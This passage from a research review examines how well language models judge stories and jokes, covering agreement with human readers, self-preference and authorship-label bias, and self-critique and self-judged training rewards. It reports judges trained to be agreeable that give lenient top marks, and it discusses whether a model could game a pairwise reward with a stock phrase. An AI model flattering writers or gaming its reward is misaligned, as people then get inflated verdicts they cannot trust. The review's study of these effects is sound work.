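| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People also rated the machine-written stories slightly higher on every quality except surprise, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. Llama therefore exaggerated people's preference more than it contradicted it. More seriously, Llama gave every machine-written story full marks on six qualities, including originality and overall creativity, so it could not rank those stories. For the human-written stories, the rank correlation between Llama's ratings and people's was 0.23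 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

The human ratings are an unreliable standard. Each story had only about two raters, so the averages are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. Nine in ten participants were native Italian speakers who could read every story in Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories. Anyone who read those translations was comparing machine prose with machine prose, which may be why people saw so little difference.

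*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared only machine-written stories. For each of 20 premises, it paired a story by GPT-5 with one by GPT-4o twice, changing the setting for how long GPT-5 reasoned, and a story by DeepSeek-R1 with one by DeepSeek-V3 once. Seven students of English and psychology chose the better story in each of the 60 pairs. The automatic judge, which combined two Llama models and Qwen3.5-397B, rated each story separately on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and the story with the higher average counted as its choice.

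| Pair | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The gap between 55.2 and 98.3 per cent exaggerates how much the students and the judge disagree, because the first figure is a share of votes and the second is a share of pairs. If the students had split four to three for GPT-5 in every pair, GPT-5 would have won 57 per cent of the votes, but a judge that always agreed with the majority would have chosen it every time.

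The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence against the judge. Its overall choice matched the students' in only 6 of the 20. The judge chose R1 in 19 pairs, so a majority of students preferred R1 in at most seven. Seven out of 20 could easily be chance, so the students may have had no real preference between the two models, and they did not share the judge's strong preference for R1.

### What is being compared

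The same judge had done well in an earlier test on 97 older stories. The researchers drew its examples from a fifth of them, and its ratings of the rest correlated with readers' at 0.644. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the researchers had used the same stories to choose which model would rate which quality. The collection also mixed stories by people with stories by language models from 2023, many of them weak, so a judge could get much of the order right by noticing obvious faults. GPT-5 and GPT-4o seldom leave obvious faults, and the students agreed on the better story only 51.9 per cent of the time because they cared about different qualities. They don't seem to have been careless, since for six of the seven, the overall choice closely followed their choice on one particular quality.

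*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) reports much better agreement. Its judge, Google's Gemma 3 12B, agreed with people 89.9 per cent of the time, and people agreed with one another 91.6 per cent of the time. But the judge answered narrow questions about 100 stories and was not asked which story was better.

| Question | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
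|---|---|---|
| Does the story follow the prompt? | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Is it complete? | 100% | 94.1% |
| Is it coherent? | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Which of nine genres is it? | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Is it humorous, sombre or neutral? | 84.6% | 81.7% |

Some of these figures are easy to reach. In the main experiment, Gemma called at least 99.5 per cent of the stories from each writing system but one coherent, so a judge that always answered "coherent" would probably have agreed with people about as often. The genre result is more impressive, because a guess among nine genres would seldom be right.

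Ranking whole systems can also be easier than ranking stories. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had people rate the output of three methods for training Llama 3.1 8B to write more varied stories. People gave two of the methods about 4.0 out of 5 for quality and the third 1.8. The automatic measures produced the same order, with scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.53 out of 1. But by those measures the third method finished fewer than 2 per cent of its stories, so almost any judge would have put it last. And averaging cannot remove a consistent bias like the one in the DeepSeek comparison, where more pairs would only have made the judge's result look more certain.

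In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model and human reviewers compared the same 30 pairs of texts. They agreed on which text better followed its instructions in 63.3 per cent of pairs (kappa 0.54), but on which was better creative writing in only 40.0 per cent (kappa 0.08). Reviewers could declare a tie, so guessing would score below 50 per cent. Only one person reviewed each pair, so part of the drop may come from differences in taste between reviewers.

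When the researchers swapped the order of the texts, the judge kept its verdict on creative quality in 83.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 76.7 per cent for following instructions. Its answers to the harder question were therefore not random, which shows that a judge can have consistent preferences that differ from people's.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found a similar divide in short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 100 texts by people and 100 by GPT-3.5. On the human texts, the average rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.40 for originality and 0.35 for elaboration, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Giving a model examples of human ratings, combining several models' votes or having models debate brought no consistent improvement.

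### Three causes of apparent self-preference

Tutone and colleagues call Llama's high marks for machine-written stories a self-preference bias, but Llama had written none of the stories. The Oogiri judges also favoured machine-written jokes in general more than their own. A judge might rate machine-written text too highly because it recognises its own work, because it favours a style that many models share, or because a label names the author. A model may also rate its own work highly without bias, because the work is good.

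In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by removing the prose. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients covering events, characters, settings and style. Each model chose 30 sets of 20 ingredients. Every model then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them.

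At first, several models seemed to favour their own sets. GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points above the others, though Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's sets were. They also left out two judges whose ratings barely varied (at least 81 per cent fell on two neighbouring points of the scale). The average preference for a model's own sets fell to 0.003 points. With all ten judges it was 0.18 points, but this was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed the preference to vary between judges.

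This is good evidence that unadjusted scores overstate self-preference, but weaker evidence that models don't favour their own stories, because a list of ingredients contains little that would help a model recognise its own work. In earlier research that Chae and colleagues discuss, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more.

Recognition can't explain the results of the two studies described above, since none of the judges had written any of the stories. Shared style is a more plausible explanation, but it is hard to tell which features matter. One proposal is that models give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama rated stories lower on all 11 qualities when they were less predictable to it. But in the study of psychological depth, the combined judge preferred the reasoning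 models' stories even though they were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges.

Sentence length may partly explain the judge's scores. The judge gave stories with shorter sentences much higher scores for engagement (a correlation of −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 hardly differ in sentence length, so the judge must also have been responding to something else, perhaps a polish that the researchers could not measure.

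Chae and colleagues paired sets of story ingredients that a judge had rated almost equally, one chosen by the judge and one by another model. They then had the judge rate the sets again, with each labelled as either the judge's own or another language model's. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on average, and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as another's. When the models rated research proposals instead of story ingredients, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

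Labels can also work against machine-written text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, with GPT-4's versions in the same 30 styles. Both people and AI judges chose a GPT-4 passage more often when its label credited it to a human. The effect was about as large as a rise from 33 to 67 per cent for the AI judges and from 43 to 57 per cent for people.

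### When does agreement count as comprehension?

A judge's agreement with readers has to be compared with the agreement ceiling, which can be worked out from how often readers agree with one another. In the study of psychological depth, two students made the same overall choice 51.9 per cent of the time. If a share p of readers prefers the more popular story, two readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the ceiling is p itself:

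> highest possible match = ½ + ½ × √(2 × 0.519 − 1) = 0.60

Even a perfect judge would match a single student at most 60 per cent of the time. This ceiling assumes that every pair divided the readers equally, and it is lower if some pairs divided them more than others. Based on the published votes, the actual judge matched a student about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to the ceiling. However, always choosing the reasoning model's story, without reading either one, would match a student 55.2 per cent of the time, and the judge's choices differed from that rule in only one pair out of 60.

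A model's agreement with people should therefore also be higher than a crude rule can achieve on the same stories. *LitBench* balanced the lengths of its stories so that a rule based on length wouldn't work, but other crude rules still may. Some of the trained judges with only about a billion parameters predicted Reddit's votes nearly as well as much larger ones, and better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had probably learned which subjects and styles the forum likes, since such small models are unlikely to follow a plot better than Claude does. In the Persian study, simple statistics on the words in a text, such as how varied they were, tracked people's ratings of originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best model judge did.

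Researchers could test comprehension more directly by changing a story's plot but not its style, for example by replacing "drove" with "walked" in the story about Ilse. A judge that reliably preferred the corrected version could not be relying on length, polish or the author's name. This test would be harder to build for a clumsy ending or a flat character, because fixing either usually changes much more than one word.

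## Why would the two abilities come apart?

GPT-4o accepted two-thirds of the puns that researchers had ruined with a sound-alike word, so it could write puns without reliably telling when one fails. But small Qwen models picked better stories from their own drafts than random selection would have, which may mean that judging stories is easier for them than writing them. A single cause would not easily explain both results.

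### Learning by imitating expert text

*The Generative AI Paradox* attributes the gap to training that rewards a model for imitating expert text. A page of fiction contains the novelist's sentences but seldom the reasons for choosing them. On this account, models should do well when following a familiar form is enough and badly when they have to check whether the form still makes sense. The pun results are consistent with this, since a stock formula alone sometimes misled GPT-4o.

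But learning to imitate text does not by itself put production ahead of comprehension. Davidson and colleagues in effect tested this with 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked the models what cures the disease and, separately, whether Hoibalbali cures it. In all four model families, the models learned to judge the claim before they learned to supply the name. One model, Phi-4 Mini, was still better at judging when training ended.

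The models already knew how to answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation teaches a model to judge from scratch. A one-line fact also demands far less of a model than a plot does. But if models are better at writing jokes and stories than at comprehending them, there must be some further reason that doesn't apply to simple facts. Davidson and colleagues think the paradox concerns a different class of task, and they leave open why the two gaps run in opposite directions.

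A weaker version of the imitation account is easier to defend. The internet contains a vast number of jokes and stories, but few explanations of why a joke works and probably even fewer lists of a story's contradictions. A model that learns from this text gets much more practice at writing than at criticism. This would help explain why GPT-4o's accuracy on easy pairs of captions rose by 15 points after it trained on a few thousand examples of voters' choices.

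### Finding a good text and checking one

To write a joke, a model has to find a good line among an enormous number of possible ones, whereas to judge a joke it only has to assess the line it is given. This suggests that models should be better at comprehension than at production, and computer scientists can make the argument exact for some problems.

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one can take far longer. A network of 20 points, all joined to one another, has about 60 million billion possible routes, and in a sparser network perhaps only a few of them use connections that exist. Motwani and colleagues point out that any checker can be turned into a writer by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between the two abilities lies in how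 much computation the search takes. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can learn to check answers without learning to find them. Their theorem concerns a judge made from a language model's own probabilities. The more training has raised the probability of a text, the higher its score:

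> score = β × ln(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Here β is a fixed scale factor. Such a judge might seem to be at a disadvantage, because it can raise its score for a correct answer only by becoming more likely to write that answer. The theorem shows that the increase can be tiny. Suppose the judge must score every correct answer above every incorrect one by at least a margin δ. It can do so even if its chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than this factor:

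> exp(δ ÷ β)

One way to build the judge is to multiply the original probability of each correct answer by that factor, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1. If δ and β are equal, the factor is about 2.7. A model that originally wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts could then be a perfect judge and still write correct answers fewer than three times in a billion.

An experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of routes in which only one route was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the model scored the Hamiltonian cycle higher 99.3 per cent of the time. When asked to write routes itself, it never produced a correct one, even for networks it had trained on.

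The theorem shows only that such a judge can exist, not that ordinary training will produce one. An accurate judge may also have learned something shallow. In other tests, Razin and colleagues found that judges of this type relied heavily on the particular words in an answer. They did worse than another common type of judge when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers.

A larger difficulty is that the theorem requires a fixed set of correct answers, and there is no such set for funny captions or good stories. Motwani and colleagues think the search argument is even stronger for fiction, because a story has to be new as well as good, and the easiest ideas to find are usually familiar. But a judge also needs to know what is familiar to recognise what is new. Motwani and colleagues accept that a judge of fiction can only estimate quality. Using those estimates to choose stories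 raises the average quality but can't guarantee a good story.

Checks that are easy in theory can also be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues had models solve four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and then judge their own solutions. Discarding the solutions a model judged wrong improved accuracy only for the largest models. Qwen-2 72B's accuracy rose from 8.8 per cent on a single attempt to 25.8 per cent, while Qwen-2 7B's did not improve from 2.1 per cent. The smaller model produced an average of nearly three correct solutions in 128 attempts at each puzzle but could not pick them out.

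Confirming that two given sentences about Ilse's car contradict each other requires no search, but finding the contradiction in a long story does, because the judge has to consider many pairs of sentences. The search argument therefore gives reason to expect models to be good at confirming a plot hole that somebody has pointed out, but not at finding one. It does fit GPT-4's record with mechanical constraints, such as fixed words in set positions, which GPT-4 was often better at judging than satisfying.

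### How much the training text says about a subject

The results with invented facts suggest that a model needs less exposure to a fact to judge claims about it than to state it. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish three regimes. With too little exposure, a model can neither state the fact nor judge claims about it. With more, it can judge claims but not reliably state the fact. With enough, it can do both. One likely reason is that judging requires only choosing between "true" and "false", while stating a name requires getting each of its tokens right in turn.

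They looked for the same regimes in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 using events from 2002 to 2024. Closing prices for the S&P 500 share index represented heavily covered facts, basketball scores moderately covered ones, and winning lottery numbers barely covered ones. Older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third. The models reached the third regime earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for the lottery.

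Basketball games from around 2013 were in the middle. GPT 5.4 could state the score of such a game about half the time. It accepted a correct score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and each asks GPT 5.4 whether their version is right. If its two answers are independent, the chance that it supports only the person who is right is:

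> 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

The chance that it supports only the person who is wrong is 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4 per cent.

Later training can reopen a gap between the two abilities after it has closed. When Davidson and colleagues trained their open models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge those facts declined more slowly and stopped falling at a higher level.

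These findings seem to conflict with an earlier result by Song and colleagues, who tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions. Filtering the models' answers by their own judgements improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for models of every size. Song and colleagues had expected this because they thought a model that had not learned a fact would be no better at checking it than at stating it.

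Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap exists only in the middle regime, and that models may have seen the trivia often enough for the gap to have closed. The scores don't fit this well, because models in the third regime should answer most of the questions correctly, but Qwen-2 72B answered only 41 per cent correctly and the 1.5B version 14 per cent. Davidson and colleagues could still be right if each model knew some of the facts thoroughly and had never learned most of the others.

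A difference in method may explain more. Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia but would accept Canberra if someone suggested it. The test used by Davidson and colleagues would record a gap, because it supplies the right answer for the model to judge. Song and colleagues would find none, because Canberra never appears among the model's own answers. Both results could be correct, but only the kind of gap Song and colleagues looked for would help a model improve its answers on its own.

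Exposure matters most clearly for jokes that depend on a fact. GPT-4o Mini, for instance, missed that a joke about Tide referred to the craze for eating laundry pods. Exposure to criticism may matter too. Song and colleagues suggest that most models could check mathematics but not Sudoku because their training data contained many examples of checked mathematics and few of checked Sudoku. They did not test this explanation, but it would also apply to stories, since there are few written examples of people checking a plot for contradictions.

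### Judges trained to be agreeable

Developers train chatbots on people's preferences, and people may prefer answers that agree with them or praise their work. Sakabe and colleagues suggested that such training makes models less likely to give jokes low marks. Two results on stories are consistent with this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B gave every machine-written story full marks on six qualities. Qwen2.5 7B gave coherent and incoherent stories almost the same rating, although a probe of its hidden states could usually tell them apart.

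Leniency alone would not make GPT-4.1 rate machine-written jokes above the best human ones, because a judge that adds one point to every mark still puts the jokes in the same order. Leniency can hide differences between jokes, though, when many marks reach the top of the scale, as Llama's did.

A tendency to answer yes is also different from a tendency to judge texts generously. A model that tends to say yes may wrongly call a sentence a pun, which looks generous, but it may also report a contradiction in a story that has none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported contradictions in about 31 per cent of consistent short stories. Those errors could come partly from a tendency to say yes, but not from generosity towards the writer.

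Davidson and colleagues measured a related bias, the rate at which a model accepts true claims minus the rate at which it rejects false ones. GPT 5.4's bias was slightly negative on the basketball games from around 2013, meaning it was a little sceptical. Across the study, more reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false claims, but reduced the bias in Gemini 3. Smaller models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them) kept the ability to accept true claims better than the ability to reject false ones. The researchers see this as consistent with a tendency to agree.

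A direct test would compare judges that differ only in whether they had been trained to be agreeable. Sakabe and colleagues couldn't make that comparison, because they used three finished commercial models. Two other studies provide partial evidence:

- Song and colleagues used base models, which had learned to predict text but had received no later training on preferences. When these models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, the commonest score was 10 for every model. Some of the answers deserved it, but a model evidently does not need agreeableness training to give high marks.
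- Spangher and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two models as judges of texts. On stories, post-training made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B and improved Gemma 3 12B by 0.07, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models improved in the two other fields tested.

The comparison by Spangher and colleagues shows that post-training did not damage the judges' ability to rank texts. It can't show whether the judges' marks became more generous, because its scale depends only on the order of the texts. Post-training also teaches much besides agreeableness. To isolate the effect of agreeableness, researchers could train two copies of one base model, rewarding agreeable answers in only one, and have both mark the same ruined puns.

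### Taste that resists being put into words

People often agree that one story is better than another without being able to say why. If some of what they value can't be written down, a judge working from instructions will miss it. Spangher and colleagues (October 2026) tried to measure how much is lost in this way, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from mathematics, programming, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were ones people had made for their own purposes, such as voting for a joke or accepting a paper. The researchers turned them into 42 prediction tasks and compared three kinds of predictor:

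1. **Programs.** These check features that software can measure, such as how a story divides into paragraphs.
2. **Programs and written criteria.** A language model also scores each text on criteria stated in words. For jokes, the most useful included misdirection followed by a reveal.
3. **The full model.** Llama 3.1 8B trains directly on the texts and the human judgements, with or without the criterion scores as additional information.

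The researchers used several automatic methods to find criteria and kept searching until new ones added little. They measured each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that was not preferred. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that words can capture is then:

> articulable share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

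The paper's tables show that about 85 per cent of preference in humour can be articulated, almost the same as in programming (86 per cent) and well above fiction and peer review (both about 61 per cent). This explains two statements that appear to conflict: the paper calls humour highly articulable, but also lists it with fiction and peer review as fields where only 61 to 85 per cent of preference can be articulated. Humour differs from programming in that programs alone capture only about 30 per cent of the preference. People's reasons for liking a joke are mostly possible to state but hard to turn into a mechanical test.

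The table gives the AUCs for four of the tasks.

| Human judgement to predict | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Staff picks in a hashtag joke game | 0.569 | 0.703 | 0.732 | 88% |
| Reddit votes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Stories in the Wigleaf Top 50, an editors' list | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 100% |

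The contrast between humour and fiction is clearest in votes. Adding criteria found by three other methods, and an allowance for undiscovered ones, raises the share explained to about 95 per cent for jokes and about 73 per cent for stories. This narrows the gap, but votes on stories are still harder to explain in words.

The figure for the hashtag game is much less secure. In another of the paper's tables, the researchers' own criteria reach only 0.579, even when combined with the other methods' criteria and the allowance. That would lower the articulable share from 88 per cent to 34. The best single method in that table reached 0.633 on its own, but this still gives a share of only 57 per cent. The median for humour would change little because it depends on several tasks, but the hashtag game is poor evidence that humour is easy to articulate.

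The full model might also have an advantage because it learned irrelevant cues. Spangher and colleagues identified 70 such cues for story votes, including short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. Removing everything in the model's scores that these cues could predict lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the 0.665 for written criteria. For jokes, a similar correction lowered it from 0.747 to 0.641, below the written criteria. The correction also removes real quality that correlates with a cue, so the researchers treat a result like the one for jokes as uninformative, not as evidence that joke preferences contain nothing beyond words.

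One pair of stories, written for a prompt about a necromancer, suggests what the written criteria miss. The predictor that used those criteria gave the higher rank to a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. The full model gave it to a first-person account with no dialogue. Across 7,236 machine-written stories, the written criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. No readers judged these stories, so the comparison shows how the two predictors differ but not which one better matches readers' taste.

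The editors' list suggests that preferences in fiction are not always hard to put into words. But neither predictor did much better than chance on that list, so they captured little preference that could be divided into what words can express and what they can't. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be wider when more people contributed to each judgement (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues link this to the idea that groups share norms they never state. They also acknowledge that the number of people mostly reflects the type of judgement, such as a crowd's votes or an editor's choice, and that the type could explain the correlation instead.

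All these shares depend on criteria that software found and a language model applied. No expert wrote a rubric for the study. If a novelist could state a standard that the model could not apply, the method would still count that standard as impossible to articulate.

### Which cause fits which failure

Models seem to accept ruined puns mainly because they don't check whether the pun works. Asking GPT-5.1 for an explanation removed most of its errors on false sound-alike picture puns. Reversing the question removed about a third, which is roughly the share that a tendency to agree might explain. Imitation explains why models find a familiar form so convincing.

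A model that can't explain a topical joke may never have been exposed to the fact the joke depends on. A model may miss a plot hole because judging a long story requires searching it for inconsistencies. When a model registers an incoherent sentence but still rates the story highly, leniency is a plausible explanation, though the model may also have learned little about how to use such information in a rating.

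When models choose the wrong joke, it seems to be mostly because they don't know the audience well enough. The results on Reddit votes suggest that much of this knowledge could be written down, and GPT-4o learned a good deal of it from examples. For stories, though, even a carefully prepared rubric leaves out a substantial part of what readers reward, so a judge would also need to learn from readers' choices.

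None of the five causes explains well why judges prefer machine-written text. Leniency would raise the marks of human writing too. Tacit taste would make a judge miss what readers like, but it wouldn't make the judge favor another model's prose. Imitation might produce this bias if models preferred the text they found most predictable, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

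## Can a model improve its writing by judging its own drafts?

A judge that misses part of what readers value may still help a writer choose among several drafts. There are three ways to use a model's judgement of its own writing. The model can write the story about Ilse four times and keep the version it ranks highest. It can reread one version, notice that Ilse has sold her car and rewrite the last sentence. Developers can also use its verdicts as rewards in training, so that its first drafts improve. Choosing among drafts can't produce anything better than the best of them. Revision and training can, but a mistaken verdict then changes the writing itself.

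### Choosing among finished drafts

Motwani and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models and found that their stories were better when the models chose among their own drafts. The 8B model improved more than the 4B, though GPT-5.2 was the only judge of the improvement. Each model compared every draft with every other, which takes six comparisons for four drafts and 120 for sixteen.

Comparing drafts seems to work better than scoring them one at a time. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* used a language model to judge jokes on 17 features, such as exaggeration and wordplay, and fitted weights to predict which of two jokes people would choose. The predictions were right for 63, 58 and 45 per cent of pairs in three collections when the model rated each joke separately, and for 83, 64 and 77 per cent when it compared the two jokes on each feature.

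Even a judge that agrees well with people can only choose among the drafts the writer produces. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind writing app built on Gemini models. The app's more advanced versions generate several candidates for a scene or plan, have a model list each one's strengths and weaknesses, and keep the best. To compare versions of the app, the team built an automatic judge with 63 guidelines taken mostly from books on storytelling. The judge's preferences between screenplays correlated at 0.83 with people's.

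When 25 writers tried the app, several praised its scenes and structure, but others called its writing "generic" or "corny". A judge can rank machine-written screenplays much as people do without making any of them distinctive. Mirowski and colleagues suspect that guidelines against inconsistency may filter out the odd turns that experienced writers find useful.

### Revising after a critique

Early results on self-correction were discouraging. Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often did worse on reasoning problems after reviewing their own answers without outside help, because they changed correct answers to wrong ones. Since then, developers have trained models with rewards for correct answers, and these models often check and redo steps before they answer. That progress is clearest on problems with checkable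 answers. Fiction has no single right answer, so a revision can improve a draft without correcting an error, but it can also spoil a good one.

In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote children's stories based on Persian proverbs, criticised them and rewrote them. People who did not know which version was which preferred the revised story in 26 of 40 pairs (65 per cent). If revision made no difference, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. The revised stories were compared only with first drafts, and a second attempt written without a critique might have won as often.

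The quality of the critic also seemed to matter. When the smaller Gemma 3 12B wrote the stories, criticism from the 27B model raised their scores much more than the 12B model's own criticism did. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the stories on the same criteria the critic had used, so the revisions were directed at the qualities being scored. In the 40 pairs that people judged, changes in Gemini's scores were only weakly related to people's preferences. The strongest correlation was 0.24, for creativity, and was not statistically significant.

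Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, separate the critic from the writer. Three copies of a model, each with a different persona, write science-fiction stories of about 300 words. Each copy comments on the others' drafts, then revises its own using the comments it received. It never sees the others' revisions, which is meant to keep the three stories from becoming too similar. The process runs for three rounds.

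With Llama 3.2 3B as the writer, GPT-4o's scores on five qualities averaged 4.00 out of 5 for this method, 3.84 for a rival method in which the copies read and discussed one another's drafts, and 3.54 for stories written in one attempt. Scores for the single-attempt stories varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, versus about 0.3 after review, so much of the gain may come from improving very poor drafts.

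Nine students rated the reviewed stories about as highly as GPT-4o did, and the correlations between their ratings and its scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. But the students didn't rate stories from the other methods, so the study can't show that people would prefer the reviewed ones. The method also uses about nine times as much computation as a single attempt, so it would be fairer to compare it with generating nine stories and keeping the best.

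Additional rounds of revision eventually stop helping. In *LLM Review*, most scores peaked at three rounds. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar plateau after two or three rounds between a writer and an editor. By then, some stories had already received full marks from the editor, so their scores could not reflect any further improvement.

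*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) had people rate models' successive edits to documents over ten steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it inserted so much text that the meaning drifted and people's ratings fell. GPT-4o made more mistakes but changed less, and its improvements lasted better. People disliked heavy insertions even when each one was correct, so a critic that checks edits one by one could approve a series of edits that makes the document worse.

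The best evidence on humour from human raters comes from the SemEval-2026 contest. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that plans a joke, writes 12 candidates, lists their weaknesses, rewrites one or two and picks a winner. The system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tied in all three languages with a simple prompt that the organisers gave to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judging by the ratings, its jokes would beat the simple prompt's about 56 per cent of the time in Spanish and 45 per cent in English.

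Because the two entries used different models, the tie doesn't show what revision added. Šuppa and colleagues looked through the output of successive versions and saw a clear improvement when the system began writing 12 candidates instead of four. The critique stage mainly fixed jokes that had forced in a required word. These are the team's impressions of its own system, but they suggest that extra candidates improved the jokes more than criticism did.

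### Training on the model's own verdicts

Motwani and colleagues used self-judgement as a training reward in their method, Rubric Curriculum RL. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories. A frozen copy of the original model, which training never changes, compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. The first criterion is whether the story follows the prompt. The next, plot coherence, joins after 100 training steps, and another follows every 100 steps until there are 13, ending with originality. Once there are at least two criteria, the reward for a story is:

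> reward = ½ × (share of the other stories it beats on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average share it beats on the earlier criteria)

Suppose there are four drafts and the newest criterion is character depth. The middle columns show how many of the other three each draft beats.

| Draft | Follows the prompt | Plot coherence | Character depth (newest) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
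| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

Draft B, for instance, earns ½ × 2/3 for character depth and ½ × 5/6 for the other two criteria. The average reward is always 0.5, and training makes drafts above it more likely and drafts below it less likely. Here the model would learn to write more like B and C. The model can't raise the average reward by finding a phrase that always scores well with the judge, because once every draft contains the phrase, none of them gains an advantage from it.

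Comparing stories on one criterion at a time also gives the model clearer feedback. Motwani and colleagues calculate that if a judge weighs 13 criteria equally and two stories are closely matched, one overall verdict carries only 1/169 as much information about a particular criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone. However, separate verdicts require more computation. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging them on all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt.

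Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained Qwen3-4B and one by the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8 per cent of the pairs. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it doesn't depend on an LLM judge. But the annotators compared the trained model only with its untrained version, and the comparisons with other training methods rely on GPT-5.2. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model to the untrained one on two sets of prompts.

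| Training method | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench v3 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start, each story scored alone | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| All criteria from the start, stories compared | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Criteria added on a schedule, each story scored alone | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Criteria added on a schedule, stories compared | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain comes from comparing stories. The schedule added four points on one set and one point on the other, but these gains are too small to be sure of because each FictionBench test has only 40 pairs of stories. The planned order of criteria may not matter either, since three random orders did as well or better on FictionBench. The schedule did help keep the stories varied. The full method preserved 93 per cent of the model's entropy over all of training, but without the schedule it fell to 83 per cent within 300 steps.

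The gains were smaller with other judges. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories 59 per cent of the time on the second set, but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the untrained model's stories. The trained models were also small. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. Training helped the larger models more, according to the automatic judge, but nobody has shown that this pattern continues to leading models.

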